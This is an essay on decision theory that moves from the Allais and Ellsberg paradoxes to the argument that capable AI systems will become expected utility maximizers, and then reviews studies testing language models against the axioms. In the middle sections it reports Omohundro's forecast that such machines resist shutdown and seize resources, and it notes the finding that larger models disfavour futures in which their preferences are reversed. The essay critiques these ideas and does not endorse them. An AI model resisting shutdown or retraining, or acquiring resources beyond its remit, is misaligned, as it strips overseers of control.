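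They explain the choices as a mistake. People who offer bets in ordinary life can often manipulate the odds, so avoiding unclear odds is a good habit, and subjects carry it into experiments where it does not apply. This may be true of many subjects, but, like Roberts's explanation, it does not fit Ellsberg's deliberate violators.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that an aversion to free information reflects a trade-off. Information has value even for a person facing ambiguity, but so does being bound to a plan, and when she cannot have both she may reasonably prefer the second. On this view, the woman who stays ignorant about the ball is like someone who leaves her credit card at home. The comparison is only partly fair, because someone who leaves her card at home usually thinks her later wish to spend is a weakness, while the woman with the urn considers her preferences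 reasonable both before and after.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found in 2003 that a person can follow the maxmin rule without breaking her plans if her set of distributions has a suitable structure, which they called rectangular. The set must combine every probability she considers possible for the news, such as whether the ball is yellow, with every probability she considers possible for what follows it. In the three-colour urn, she allows that yellow has any chance from 0 to 2/3, and that if the ball is not yellow, red has any chance from 1/3 to 1. Combining these gives red a chance anywhere from 1/9 to 1, although she knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. Black or yellow is then worth 0 and red or yellow 2, so the Ellsberg pattern disappears. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) studied the smooth ambiguity model, a rival theory of choice under ambiguity, and found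 that a person who follows it can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency in fewer situations than one might expect.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories do not show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. He proposes that a rational person facing ambiguity should look for robust options instead of avoiding ambiguity as such. What counts as robust depends on the other options available, so he thinks a rational person may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

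In the same special issue of Economics and Philosophy (2009), Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that it is not always rational to satisfy Savage's axioms. A person without information who obeys the axioms must arbitrarily choose a single probability distribution to act on. They think it can be more rational for her to admit that she does not know enough than to pretend that she does. On their view, rationality requires that her choices be coherent and that she can justify them, and these requirements can conflict. This explains why a thoughtful person might accept some incoherence, but not how much she should accept.

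### Buchak's defence of caring about risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak defended the Allais pattern in her 2013 book, *Risk and Rationality*. She argued that people with the same utilities and probabilities can rationally differ in how they weigh a better worst case against a chance of something much better, because they can rationally have different attitudes to risk.

In her theory, a person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the weight is the square of the chance, and winning nothing, 100 million francs and 500 million francs have utilities of 0, 5 and 10. Option B gives a 99 percent chance of at least 100 million and a 10 percent chance of 500 million, so it is worth 0.9801 × 5 + 0.01 × 5 = 4.95.

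| Option | Expected utility | Value under Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5.45 | 4.95 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| D | 1 | 0.10 |

Someone who follows this rule chooses A and D. The arithmetic resembles the 1992 version of prospect theory, but Buchak says her weights represent an attitude that a rational person may have.

Buchak's rule respects dominance, so she cannot object to the weak form of it that Gustafsson's coin trap for the Allais pattern needs. She can still avoid the trap by denying that people should always choose by their present preferences among the options still open. Gustafsson cites her book for the view that someone may follow a plan they would now prefer to abandon.

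Defenders of expected utility therefore still face Savage's kind of test, even with the money pumps. The pumps give a woman who accepts foresight and dominance, and who thinks that what might have happened is irrelevant, a reason to give up A and D even if independence never appealed to her. But if she thinks, on reflection, that a risk she has run or a plan she has made still matters, a defender has to argue with her about whether what might have happened is irrelevant, as Savage argued with Allais about his principle. An experimenter could present this principle to people, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with independence, and see how many still accept it after their own choices have cost them a dollar.

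## From "rational agents ought to" to "capable AI systems will"

A person who hears the arguments about sure losses can change her preferences, or keep them and occasionally lose money. Since 2007, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the same arguments to predict how machines will behave. They claim that sufficiently capable AI systems will stop making choices that lead to sure losses, and will therefore behave as expected utility maximizers even though people do not.

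### Expected utility as a standard for building machines

AI researchers first used expected utility as a design standard. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's best-known textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, says that a rational agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, and justifies this with axioms about lotteries. The book calls decision theory normative and contrasts it with a descriptive theory of how humans and other agents really act. It then presents the choices people make in Allais's and Ellsberg's problems as evidence that they depart from the standard.

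A design standard doesn't predict what engineers will build, and whether they build machines that maximize expected utility has no bearing on whether the standard is a good one. But an engineer who adopts it still faces the dispute over whether rational agents ought to maximize expected utility. Suppose a client wants a program to invest on her behalf, and after thinking about Allais's choices she still chooses A and D. A program that maximizes expected utility will go against her in at least one of the two choices, whatever utility function the engineer gives it. If he regards her preferences only as a fact about human psychology, he has no reason to build a different kind of program.

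### Omohundro's forecast

In 2007 Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was developing self-improving software, turned the normative standard into a forecast about AI. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. In a talk that September, he called it ironic that economists had named their rational agent after human beings, and said he expected the economic theory to be a "much better description of AI's than it is of people" (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007).

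Steve Omohundro thought it was hard to show that a system that had developed in some complicated way would obey a given list of axioms. It was easier to show that the system would waste resources by breaking them, so he began his argument there. He used the word "vulnerability" for anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by its own standards. For example, a machine that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and waste fuel.

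Evolution and markets remove some vulnerabilities, but only those that cause harm in practice. Omohundro recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered such bumpers, so evolution had not corrected the mistake. He argued that a self-improving system would look for its vulnerabilities before they did harm. If it removed them all, it would act like the rational agent of economic theory, with a utility function and a set of probabilities.

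Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008) predicts that self-improving systems will express their goals as utility functions and try to "approximate rational economic behavior". It describes such tendencies as "drives" that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

He went on to draw some alarming conclusions. Suppose a chess machine's utility is the number of games it will win in the future. If someone switches it off, it will win no more games, so it will try to stop them. More computers and energy would help it win, so it may steal them unless its designers build in some respect for property.

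### How strongly Yudkowsky and Bostrom put the claim

In 2008, Yudkowsky used the Allais switch as a lesson for people. His 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* extends the lesson to machines. In it, he asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics, and answers with a family of "coherence theorems". Roughly, these theorems show that if an agent does not defeat its own purposes, we can describe its choices with consistent probabilities and utilities.

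One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator with a budget of 100 million dollars who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs 100,000 dollars and saves three lives, and a liver transplant for one child costs a million. If he buys the transplant instead of ten available machines, he saves 29 fewer lives. To avoid this kind of waste, he has to spend as if he put a consistent price on a life, though options too large for the remaining budget complicate this a little. Yudkowsky stresses that the administrator need not have that price in mind.

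He uses a version of the switch for choices under uncertainty, making the strong claim that failing to fit the expected utility formula "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". A strategy is dominated if another strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

His conclusion about AI is much weaker. He offers expected utility as an "interim answer" to how a sufficiently advanced machine might look to us "by default and barring special cases" and "at least approximately", provided we could not see it going round in circles. He adds in a footnote that he has not really presented a theorem, only intuitive arguments that one ought to exist. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, the site for which he wrote the essay, is similarly cautious and describes such theorems only "broadly speaking".

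Yudkowsky's conclusion is about how a powerful machine appears to a human observer. He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but says we may be unable to see where the machine falls short. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a strong program cannot predict the program's mistakes, so his best prediction is that it will play good moves.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought conclusions like Omohundro's to a wide readership, but by a different argument. Bostrom begins with an agent that already has a final goal. Staying in operation and acquiring resources would help with almost any goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue both. This argument does not depend on the independence axiom. A machine that aims to win chess games and has the preference for certainty that Allais described will still usually do better if nobody switches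 it off.

### The argument as a set of premises

We can set out the argument from consistency to the behaviour of AI as follows:

1. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility is open to losses it could have avoided.
2. Capable AI systems will come to avoid such losses.
3. So capable AI systems will obey the axioms.
4. If an agent obeys the axioms, we can describe it as maximizing expected utility.
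5. So we will be able to describe capable AI systems as expected utility maximizers.

People who use money pumps to defend the norm also rely on the claim about losses, but add that a rational agent ought to avoid such losses. The forecast is instead that capable AI systems will avoid them. If that is true, these systems will obey independence even if Allais was right that a reasonable person need not, and if it is false, they may violate independence even if Savage was right that a rational person should obey it.

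### What the theorems say about losses

The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the results that writers on AI cite for the claim about losses. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he reports that none of them states that an agent must either fit the expected utility formula or be liable to choose dominated strategies.

| Result | What it establishes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
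| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage | Preferences that obey the axioms fit the formula | That breaking an axiom costs anything |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can end up with bets that lose for certain | Anything about her preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Anything about preferences or losses |
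| Wald's complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | That preferences are complete and transitive, which it assumes |

Wald's theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky thinks it is the real argument for expected utility. Suppose a delivery robot can pack for rain, pack for sun, or pack a little of each. Packing for rain is worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it is sunny, packing for sun is worth the reverse, and the compromise is worth 4 either way. Tossing a coin between the two specialized loads is worth 5 on average whatever the weather, so it dominates the compromise. The compromise also never maximizes expected utility, because at any probability of rain one of the specialized loads has an expected utility of at least 5. Avoiding dominated policies and maximizing expected utility therefore both rule out the compromise.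 But assigning these numbers already assumes that the robot's preferences rank every outcome.

Thornley accepts that money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but says they are not theorems because they rest on debatable assumptions. A commenter on his post objected that every theorem has assumptions, and proved a small theorem as an example. It shows that if an agent has a price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and no round trip ever costs it money, then its preferences are not circular. Thornley answered that this rules out only circular preferences. The commenter agreed that no theorem does everything Thornley asks for, but found his definition of a coherence theorem strange, because any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its assumptions.

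The dispute was partly about a word. More substantively, an agent with a price for every move between states has already compared every pair of states, and Thornley doubts that capable AI systems must do this.

### Agents that cannot compare everything

Completeness, part of the weak order condition, requires an agent to compare any two lotteries. In November 2007 Omohundro defended it by saying that a system may have to choose between any two outcomes: "It has to make a choice!"

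Thornley replies that an agent can choose between two things without ranking them. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

A trader could try to exploit the gap. She holds the egg, and he offers to exchange it for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar. She has no preference in either exchange, so she might accept both and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing any option you think worse than one you have already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she therefore refuses the egg less a dollar and keeps the album. Unlike McClennen's resolute woman, who had to leave the switch alone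 when she would rather have moved it, she does not act against a preference, because she does not prefer the egg less a dollar to the album. Thornley proves that the rule never requires agents to act against a preference if their strict preferences are transitive and they know in advance what offers they will get.

Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences. Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that he would need a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of reaching the same conclusion.

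The condition that the agent knows its future offers is important. Suppose an AI assistant has a preferential gap between concert tickets and restaurant dinners. On Monday it can have a ticket, or a dinner and a dollar, and it takes the ticket. On Tuesday it can have a dinner, or a ticket and a dollar, and it takes the dinner. It now has one of each, but it could have had two dollars as well. If it had known about both offers on Monday, then under Thornley's rule it would have taken the second ticket and the dollar on Tuesday.

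Thornley says that when an agent loses for this reason, we can blame its lack of knowledge rather than its preferences. This is a good answer to someone who calls the preferences irrational, but it is less useful to a forecaster, because real systems rarely know all their future offers and the two dollars are lost either way. The assistant could have avoided the loss without foresight by deciding beforehand that a ticket is worth exactly as much as a dinner. It would then have taken the extra dollar both times and would no longer have a gap.

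John Wentworth and David Lorell made an argument of this kind in *Why Not Subagents?*, posted on LessWrong in June 2023. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member can veto a change. The members can all expect to gain if they agree in advance to accept some changes that one of them dislikes in return for others. After such a deal, the committee acts much more like a single agent with complete preferences.

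This gives a reason to close gaps that exist by accident, but a designer may want to keep some. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent has a gap between running until tonight and running until next week, so a small advantage to running longer does not make it prefer to run longer. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any particular length of time. If developers build such agents, the agents will violate completeness by design.

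### Three reasons to expect machines to avoid losses

Omohundro thought that capable systems would avoid losses because they would modify themselves to do so. Others could appeal to competition and training, or to the choices of human designers. These reasons depend on different facts, some of which are doubtful.

To make itself coherent, a system must be able to find and change its own inconsistencies, and the gain must be worth the resources the change uses. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) says a system will have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his forecast, objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer, because calculating the expected utility of every action takes too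 many resources. The amount of calculation rises very quickly with the number of decisions. A system that makes ten yes-or-no decisions a day has about 10⁹⁰ possible plans for the next thirty days, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The change may also look bad from the system's present point of view. Omohundro's travelling machine has to give up one of its three preferences to stop going in circles. If it builds a successor that prefers Berkeley to Palo Alto, the successor will spend fuel to get from Palo Alto to Berkeley, although the original machine would rather have stayed. This is worthwhile if the machine really is driving in circles, but if it is never offered all three trips, it would do better to leave its preferences alone. It could also adopt a simple rule, such as never spending fuel to return to a place it has just left. The rule would stop the waste,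 but the machine would still not be an expected utility maximizer.

Competition and training put pressure on violations of expected utility theory only if the violations do some harm in situations that actually arise. Omohundro himself said that economics and evolution only put pressure on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, and Friedman's argument that markets remove inefficient firms has the same limit. Suppose a developer trains a system on a million tasks and scores it by the money it makes. If something like the Allais switch comes up once and costs two cents, while an arithmetical mistake costs a dollar in one task out of a hundred, the mistake costs 10,000 dollars in total, and training will do far more to correct the arithmetic.

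Organizations can survive competition with inconsistent preferences too. Suppose three directors rank cities for a new office. One prefers Lyon to Turin to Basel, another Turin to Basel to Lyon, and the third Basel to Lyon to Turin. By majority vote, the board prefers Lyon to Turin, Turin to Basel, and Basel to Lyon. Many companies that decide by majority vote still succeed, presumably because few people are in a position to charge them for each switch around such a cycle. Lying to a company or an AI system, or knowing something it does not, is usually an easier way to take its money, and obeying the axioms does not protect against either.

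AI systems could be expected utility maximizers by design, but only if developers wanted such systems and knew how to build them. Omohundro advised developers to choose a utility function at the outset, because otherwise the systems would eventually choose one for themselves. This advice depends on his forecast about self-modification, so it is not evidence for that forecast. Developers of today's language models do not write a utility function into them. They train a model to predict text and then adjust it with feedback and rewards, and the finished model does not necessarily try to maximize those rewards.

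### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if a capable system obeys the axioms, it is unclear how much this tells us about what it will do. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with the objection that any history of behaviour is consistent with the axioms, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that drives into the same wall all day maximizes the expected value of a utility function that assigns 1 to doing so and 0 to everything else.

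Redescribing the outcomes could reconcile both the dean's candidate and the woman who refused 24,000 dollars with the axioms. In the argument about AI, it causes trouble for the claim about losses. If a utility function may depend on everything the agent does along the way, no behaviour violates the axioms, and the conclusion is trivially true. If it may depend only on certain things, such as how much money the agent has at the end, the conclusion is substantive, but we have to know that the agent cares only about those things, which does not follow from the axioms.

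Yudkowsky supplies this knowledge in his examples. Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then an orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with. This is a loss only because we assume that she wants fruit and does not enjoy trading for its own sake. Yudkowsky says that the administrator's wish to save lives is also an assumption, and that logic alone cannot establish it.

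The axioms alone also don't imply that Omohundro's chess machine will resist being switched off. It resists because its utility is the number of games it will win in the future. A machine whose utility depends only on the quality of its next move can satisfy the axioms equally well, and it loses nothing by being switched off afterwards. The frightening part of the forecast comes from the assumption about the machine's goals. Bostrom is more open about this, since he begins with an agent that has a goal.

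Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that consistency still matters. By goal-directed behaviour she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She claims that coherence arguments imply a force towards such behaviour, which is weaker than claiming that every capable system will become goal-directed. AI Impacts adds that this force acts only on creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

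A claim about a force is easier to defend, but it yields no prediction without an estimate of how strong the force is relative to others. In the example of the million training tasks, the force was worth two cents against 10,000 dollars. For a program that trades all day against rivals who look for patterns in its trades, it could be one of the strongest forces.

### Norm, description and mechanism in the same argument

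The argument also uses "expected utility maximizer" in several senses. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro says that any agent "must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of some function, or else it is open to exploitation. Savage could have accepted a similar sentence as a norm, but Omohundro uses it as a prediction. A little later he says that it is critical to have the utility function "explicitly represented" and very important to safeguard it, which treats the function as a part of the machine.

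A representation theorem shows only that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. The agent need not store a utility function. Omohundro separately argues that we should expect a stored one because it takes few resources and makes circular preferences impossible. That seems right for a chess program, where one can count the games won. It is much less plausible for a system that has to rank everything a household or a company might want, since nobody knows how to write down such a function.

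The prediction that AI systems will protect their utility functions is affected by what those functions are. A system could guard a function stored in its memory against changes, but not one that is only our summary of how the system behaves. In the second case the system might still resist retraining, but it would need preferences about the distant future and some understanding of how retraining would change its behavior, and neither follows from the axioms.

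Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, avoid the ambiguity by specifying a future AI whose goals are realized by a utility function over states of affairs. They exclude the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which only tried to maximize a reward. Their conclusions therefore apply only if someone builds an AI with such a utility function.

A forecast that capable AI systems will obey the axioms does not require anyone to accept those axioms on reflection. Even if every capable machine came to obey independence, it would not follow that people should. The machines might obey it because it makes their calculations easier, or because their developers learned from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Conversely, a machine that pays a dollar to keep the Allais pattern may be working as it should if it acts for a client who has thought about the matter and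 would pay the dollar herself.

### A forecast with conditions

These objections do not rule out a narrower forecast. Suppose a system pursues a measurable result, repeatedly faces the same kind of choice, and gets less of that result whenever its choices conflict. If training or competition corrects these losses, its choices of that kind will probably become more consistent, and an expected utility model will predict them fairly well. The forecast does not imply that the model fits the system's other choices, or that the system contains a utility function or would object to being switched off.

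Gambles of moderate size are a good example. In Yudkowsky's first choice, the 33/34 gamble is worth about 26,200 dollars on average, against 24,000 for the certain sum. Over a thousand independent choices like this, a trading system that always takes the certain sum will almost certainly finish about 2.2 million dollars behind one that always gambles. A developer who scores systems by their total earnings will therefore train out this preference for certainty. This is Marschak's old argument about a long series of decisions, and it works better for a machine that actually faces a long series than for the people he had in mind.

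Allais's reply that most risky decisions are isolated events still holds for a system making a single choice with a fortune at stake, because there is no long run in which to correct it. The system might carry over the habit it learned on smaller gambles, or it might prefer certainty, as many people do in the text it learned from, and we can't use a money-pump argument to predict which.

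## Whether language models follow the axioms

Researchers can partly test the forecast about capable AI systems on existing language models. They can give a model the same choice hundreds of times in separate conversations, so that earlier answers do not influence later ones.

The first studies treated models as subjects in psychology experiments. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave standard problems to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and found that small changes of wording could cause large errors in its answers. The same year, Yiting Chen and colleagues found that the choices of its successor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, were more consistent with maximizing some utility function than people's choices were. This is a weaker requirement than maximizing expected utility, because an agent can rank its options consistently and still violate the independence axiom.

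### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. They showed 18 open and 5 proprietary models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the pairs that seemed most informative.

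They then used a version of Thurstone's method for comparing sensations. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities of a horse and a kayak differ by 1 and each has a variance of one half, the model should choose the better one about 84 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences coherent to the extent that such numbers reproduce its answers.

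| Property | How they measured it | Result as models became more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How firmly a model picks the same outcome when the wording or order changes | Firmer choices |
| Transitivity | The chance that three outcomes form a cycle | Below 1 percent for the largest models |
| Fit to a utility function | How well the fitted utilities predict comparisons left out of the fitting | Better predictions |
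| Expected utility | The average gap between a lottery's own utility and the weighted utilities of its outcomes | Smaller gap |

A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so a rate below 1 percent is a substantial result. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the held-out choices on average and 88.9 percent at worst. Three of the sets described numbers of lives saved, so a model could get many pairs right just by preferring larger numbers. But the fit was nearly as good for the fourth set, political policies, at 92.1 percent.

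The evidence on completeness is weaker. A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot decline to compare the options. Mazeika and colleagues present firmness only as a proxy for completeness. They count an even split as indifference, but it could also be a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes. To tell the two apart, experimenters could add ten dollars to one option and see whether the model is still split, which would suggest a gap.

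### Why a small average gap allows the Allais pattern

*Utility Engineering* tested models on two kinds of lottery. Some stated the odds, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Others left the model to infer them. For example, the paper compared the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with the utilities of victories by particular candidates. For both kinds, the gap between a lottery's utility and the value given by the expected utility formula was smaller in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge.

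This supports the forecast only on average, because Allais's choices depend on very small differences. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 0.9 to 100 million francs and 1 to 500 million francs. The expected utilities are then 0.9 for A, 0.901 for B, 0.099 for C and 0.1 for D, so the model should choose B and D. Now suppose it values A, C and D at exactly these numbers but values B at only 0.881 because B might pay nothing. It will choose A and D, although its values for the four lotteries differ from the expected utilities by an average of only 0.005.

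A large gap would not have refuted expected utility either. Thurstone's method infers the distance between two utilities from how reliably a model picks the better outcome. A model that always made the same choice between any two outcomes could obey every axiom, but its answers would show only the order of the outcomes.

A triangle whose points represent all the lotteries over three fixed outcomes allows a more direct test of independence than the average gap does. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so equally good lotteries must lie on parallel straight lines. Moving from A to B changes the chances in the same way as moving from C to D, so an agent with parallel lines must like both moves or neither. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) maps the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, over such a triangle. Neither expected utility nor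 the 1992 version of prospect theory captured the shape of these preferences, though larger models might do better.

### Order and wording

Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no firm preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" regardless of their order, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They argue that models use a fixed letter to express indifference, because the utilities fitted much better after averaging over both orders. But averaging would also cancel a meaningless habit of picking the first option, so the better fit does not show that the models are expressing indifference.

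They also translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. The rankings therefore don't depend on one particular wording, at least for those two models and for outcomes without stated odds.

Choices between gambles are less stable. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of lotteries. They asked each model ten times for every version of a pair, changing the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and what explanation they requested. They found two groups:

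- Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, chose much the same way in every version. Their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes its average payoff.
- Conversational models often changed their choices with the order of the options or the wording, and had correlations below 0.5 with the same agent.

The correlation for people was 0.14, but Ge and colleagues had selected lotteries on which people tend not to maximize the average payoff. In some versions, a list of past payoffs replaced the odds, which made the conversational models much less like the payoff maximizer and the reasoning models only moderately less like it.

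### Newer models and human-like choices

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, seem at first to contradict the forecast. They asked twelve models from four companies sixteen questions from the psychology of judgement and choice, including one of Ellsberg's, 100 times each. On the ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, newer and larger models were more often right. On the six about preferences, the newer and larger models departed from expected utility more often, and in the same direction as people. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six, the later Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

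Instructions did little to make the answers more rational. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3 percent. Adding a four-step procedure for the calculation did not help on the three questions drawn from prospect theory. Giving a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes described, reduced rational answers to those three questions by about 29 percent.

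The two studies probably disagree because they tested different kinds of models. Bini and colleagues chose their models in 2023 and 2024, before most developers trained models to reason at length. Ge and colleagues included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared open models that differ mainly in their training. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, and the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models. Increasing size alone made the open models both more human-like and more like the payoff maximizer.

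If mathematical training explains the difference, the reasoning models may simply treat a gamble as a mathematics exercise whose one correct answer is the option with the highest average payoff. An agent that maximizes its average payoff maximizes expected utility with a utility function equal to the amount of money. It would choose B and D in Allais's problem, but it would also pay a fortune to play Cramer's coin game. Few clients would want an investment program to follow that rule with their life savings. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to learn from sure losses, but these models did not learn that way.

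Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence separately in *Sparks of Rationality* and found that models satisfied these axioms more often when they could reason before answering. With neutral prompts, the small model Qwen-3-4B switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff equaled the sure sum. When the prompt told it to act like a frightened person, it never gambled, and its weights for the stated probabilities became strongly curved, which violates independence.

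Even if a model obeyed the axioms in each mood, it might not obey them across moods. A trader who could write the prompts could sell a neutral model a gamble for nearly its average payoff, tell the model to be afraid, and buy the gamble back for much less. Gustafsson's money pumps assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed, but a language model's preferences may change with its latest instruction.

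No one seems to have tested models from 2025 or 2026 on Allais's own pair of choices, so it is unclear how often current models show the Allais pattern. A new test should use the stricter method of Echenique and Tserenjigmid, because random errors can look like a systematic violation. Language models usually give varying answers to the same question, so the experimenter should ask each question many times and count a violation only if most answers favor the safer option in one choice and the riskier option in the other.

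### Bets with unknown odds

Tak and colleagues also offered Qwen-3-4B a choice between a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning and a bet on an unknown mixture. Although they tried to word the question neutrally, the model almost always chose the known chance. It had maximized the average payoff when it knew the chances, so one might have expected it to treat the unknown mixture as a 50 percent chance too and have no preference.

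A model that chooses the known urn once does not violate the sure-thing principle, since it may assign the winning colour a lower probability in the unknown urn. It shows the Ellsberg pattern only if it chooses the known urn whichever colour wins. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) presents a method suited to such questions, which judges an agent by the consistency of its choices and needs no answer key. The paper illustrates the method with choices made by language models.

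Outside experiments, people often describe odds in words. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that models rank expressions of uncertainty in a consistent order but differ widely in the probabilities they assign to them. Replacing numbers with such expressions made the models' decision weights and attitudes to loss unstable. A model that calculates well with numerical odds may therefore choose erratically when a doctor calls a complication "unlikely".

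### Remembered answers and imitation

Language models' training data probably includes Allais's and Ellsberg's problems many times, along with the textbook answers. If a model obeys independence because it recognizes the question, we learn little about what it would do in an unfamiliar case. Ge and colleagues altered the classic lotteries to reduce this risk. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) goes further by giving five models new scenarios with three options each, and then the same decisions in purely mathematical form.

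New scenarios do not rule out imitation, however. The same paper suggests that models absorb human attitudes to risk from language, because people describe gains and losses in ways that reflect those attitudes. *Utility Engineering* found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another more closely, which it attributes to overlapping training data. If several models rank two outcomes the same way, that may show only that they were trained on similar text.

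*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a way to test for imitation. Before offering a model bets on a fair coin, the experimenters tell it how people chose in an earlier experiment. They vary whether most people turned down several of the bets or accepted nearly all of them, and whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. If a model follows whichever majority it has just read about, its choices reveal little about any risk attitude of its own.

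Some inconsistencies may come from further training rather than from human text. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten of Meta's Llama models and found few violations of transitivity. All of them occurred in versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, not in those trained only to predict text. There were too few violations to determine why.

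### From stated preferences to actions

The answers in most of these studies have no consequences, and a model may have no preferences about money it cannot receive. In one example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" because it could not receive money, but then chose the $30.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to connect preferences with behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, though these answers are still statements rather than actions. Mazeika and colleagues also reported that larger models were less inclined to prefer futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Omohundro had predicted that AI systems would protect their utility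 functions, but Mazeika and colleagues say their result does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They asked seven models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

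The models could do better work, since the text they wrote when the prompt urged them to make an effort won 76.8 percent of the time. Harmful outcomes also led to worse work, although Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes themselves instead of using each model's ranking. A utility function that predicts a model's answers to questions about preferences is thus an "as if" description of those answers, and it may not predict how hard the model works.

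Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence against a purely "as if" reading. They trained simple statistical models, called linear probes, to predict an outcome's utility from a language model's internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger language models. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the language model uses that information when it chooses.

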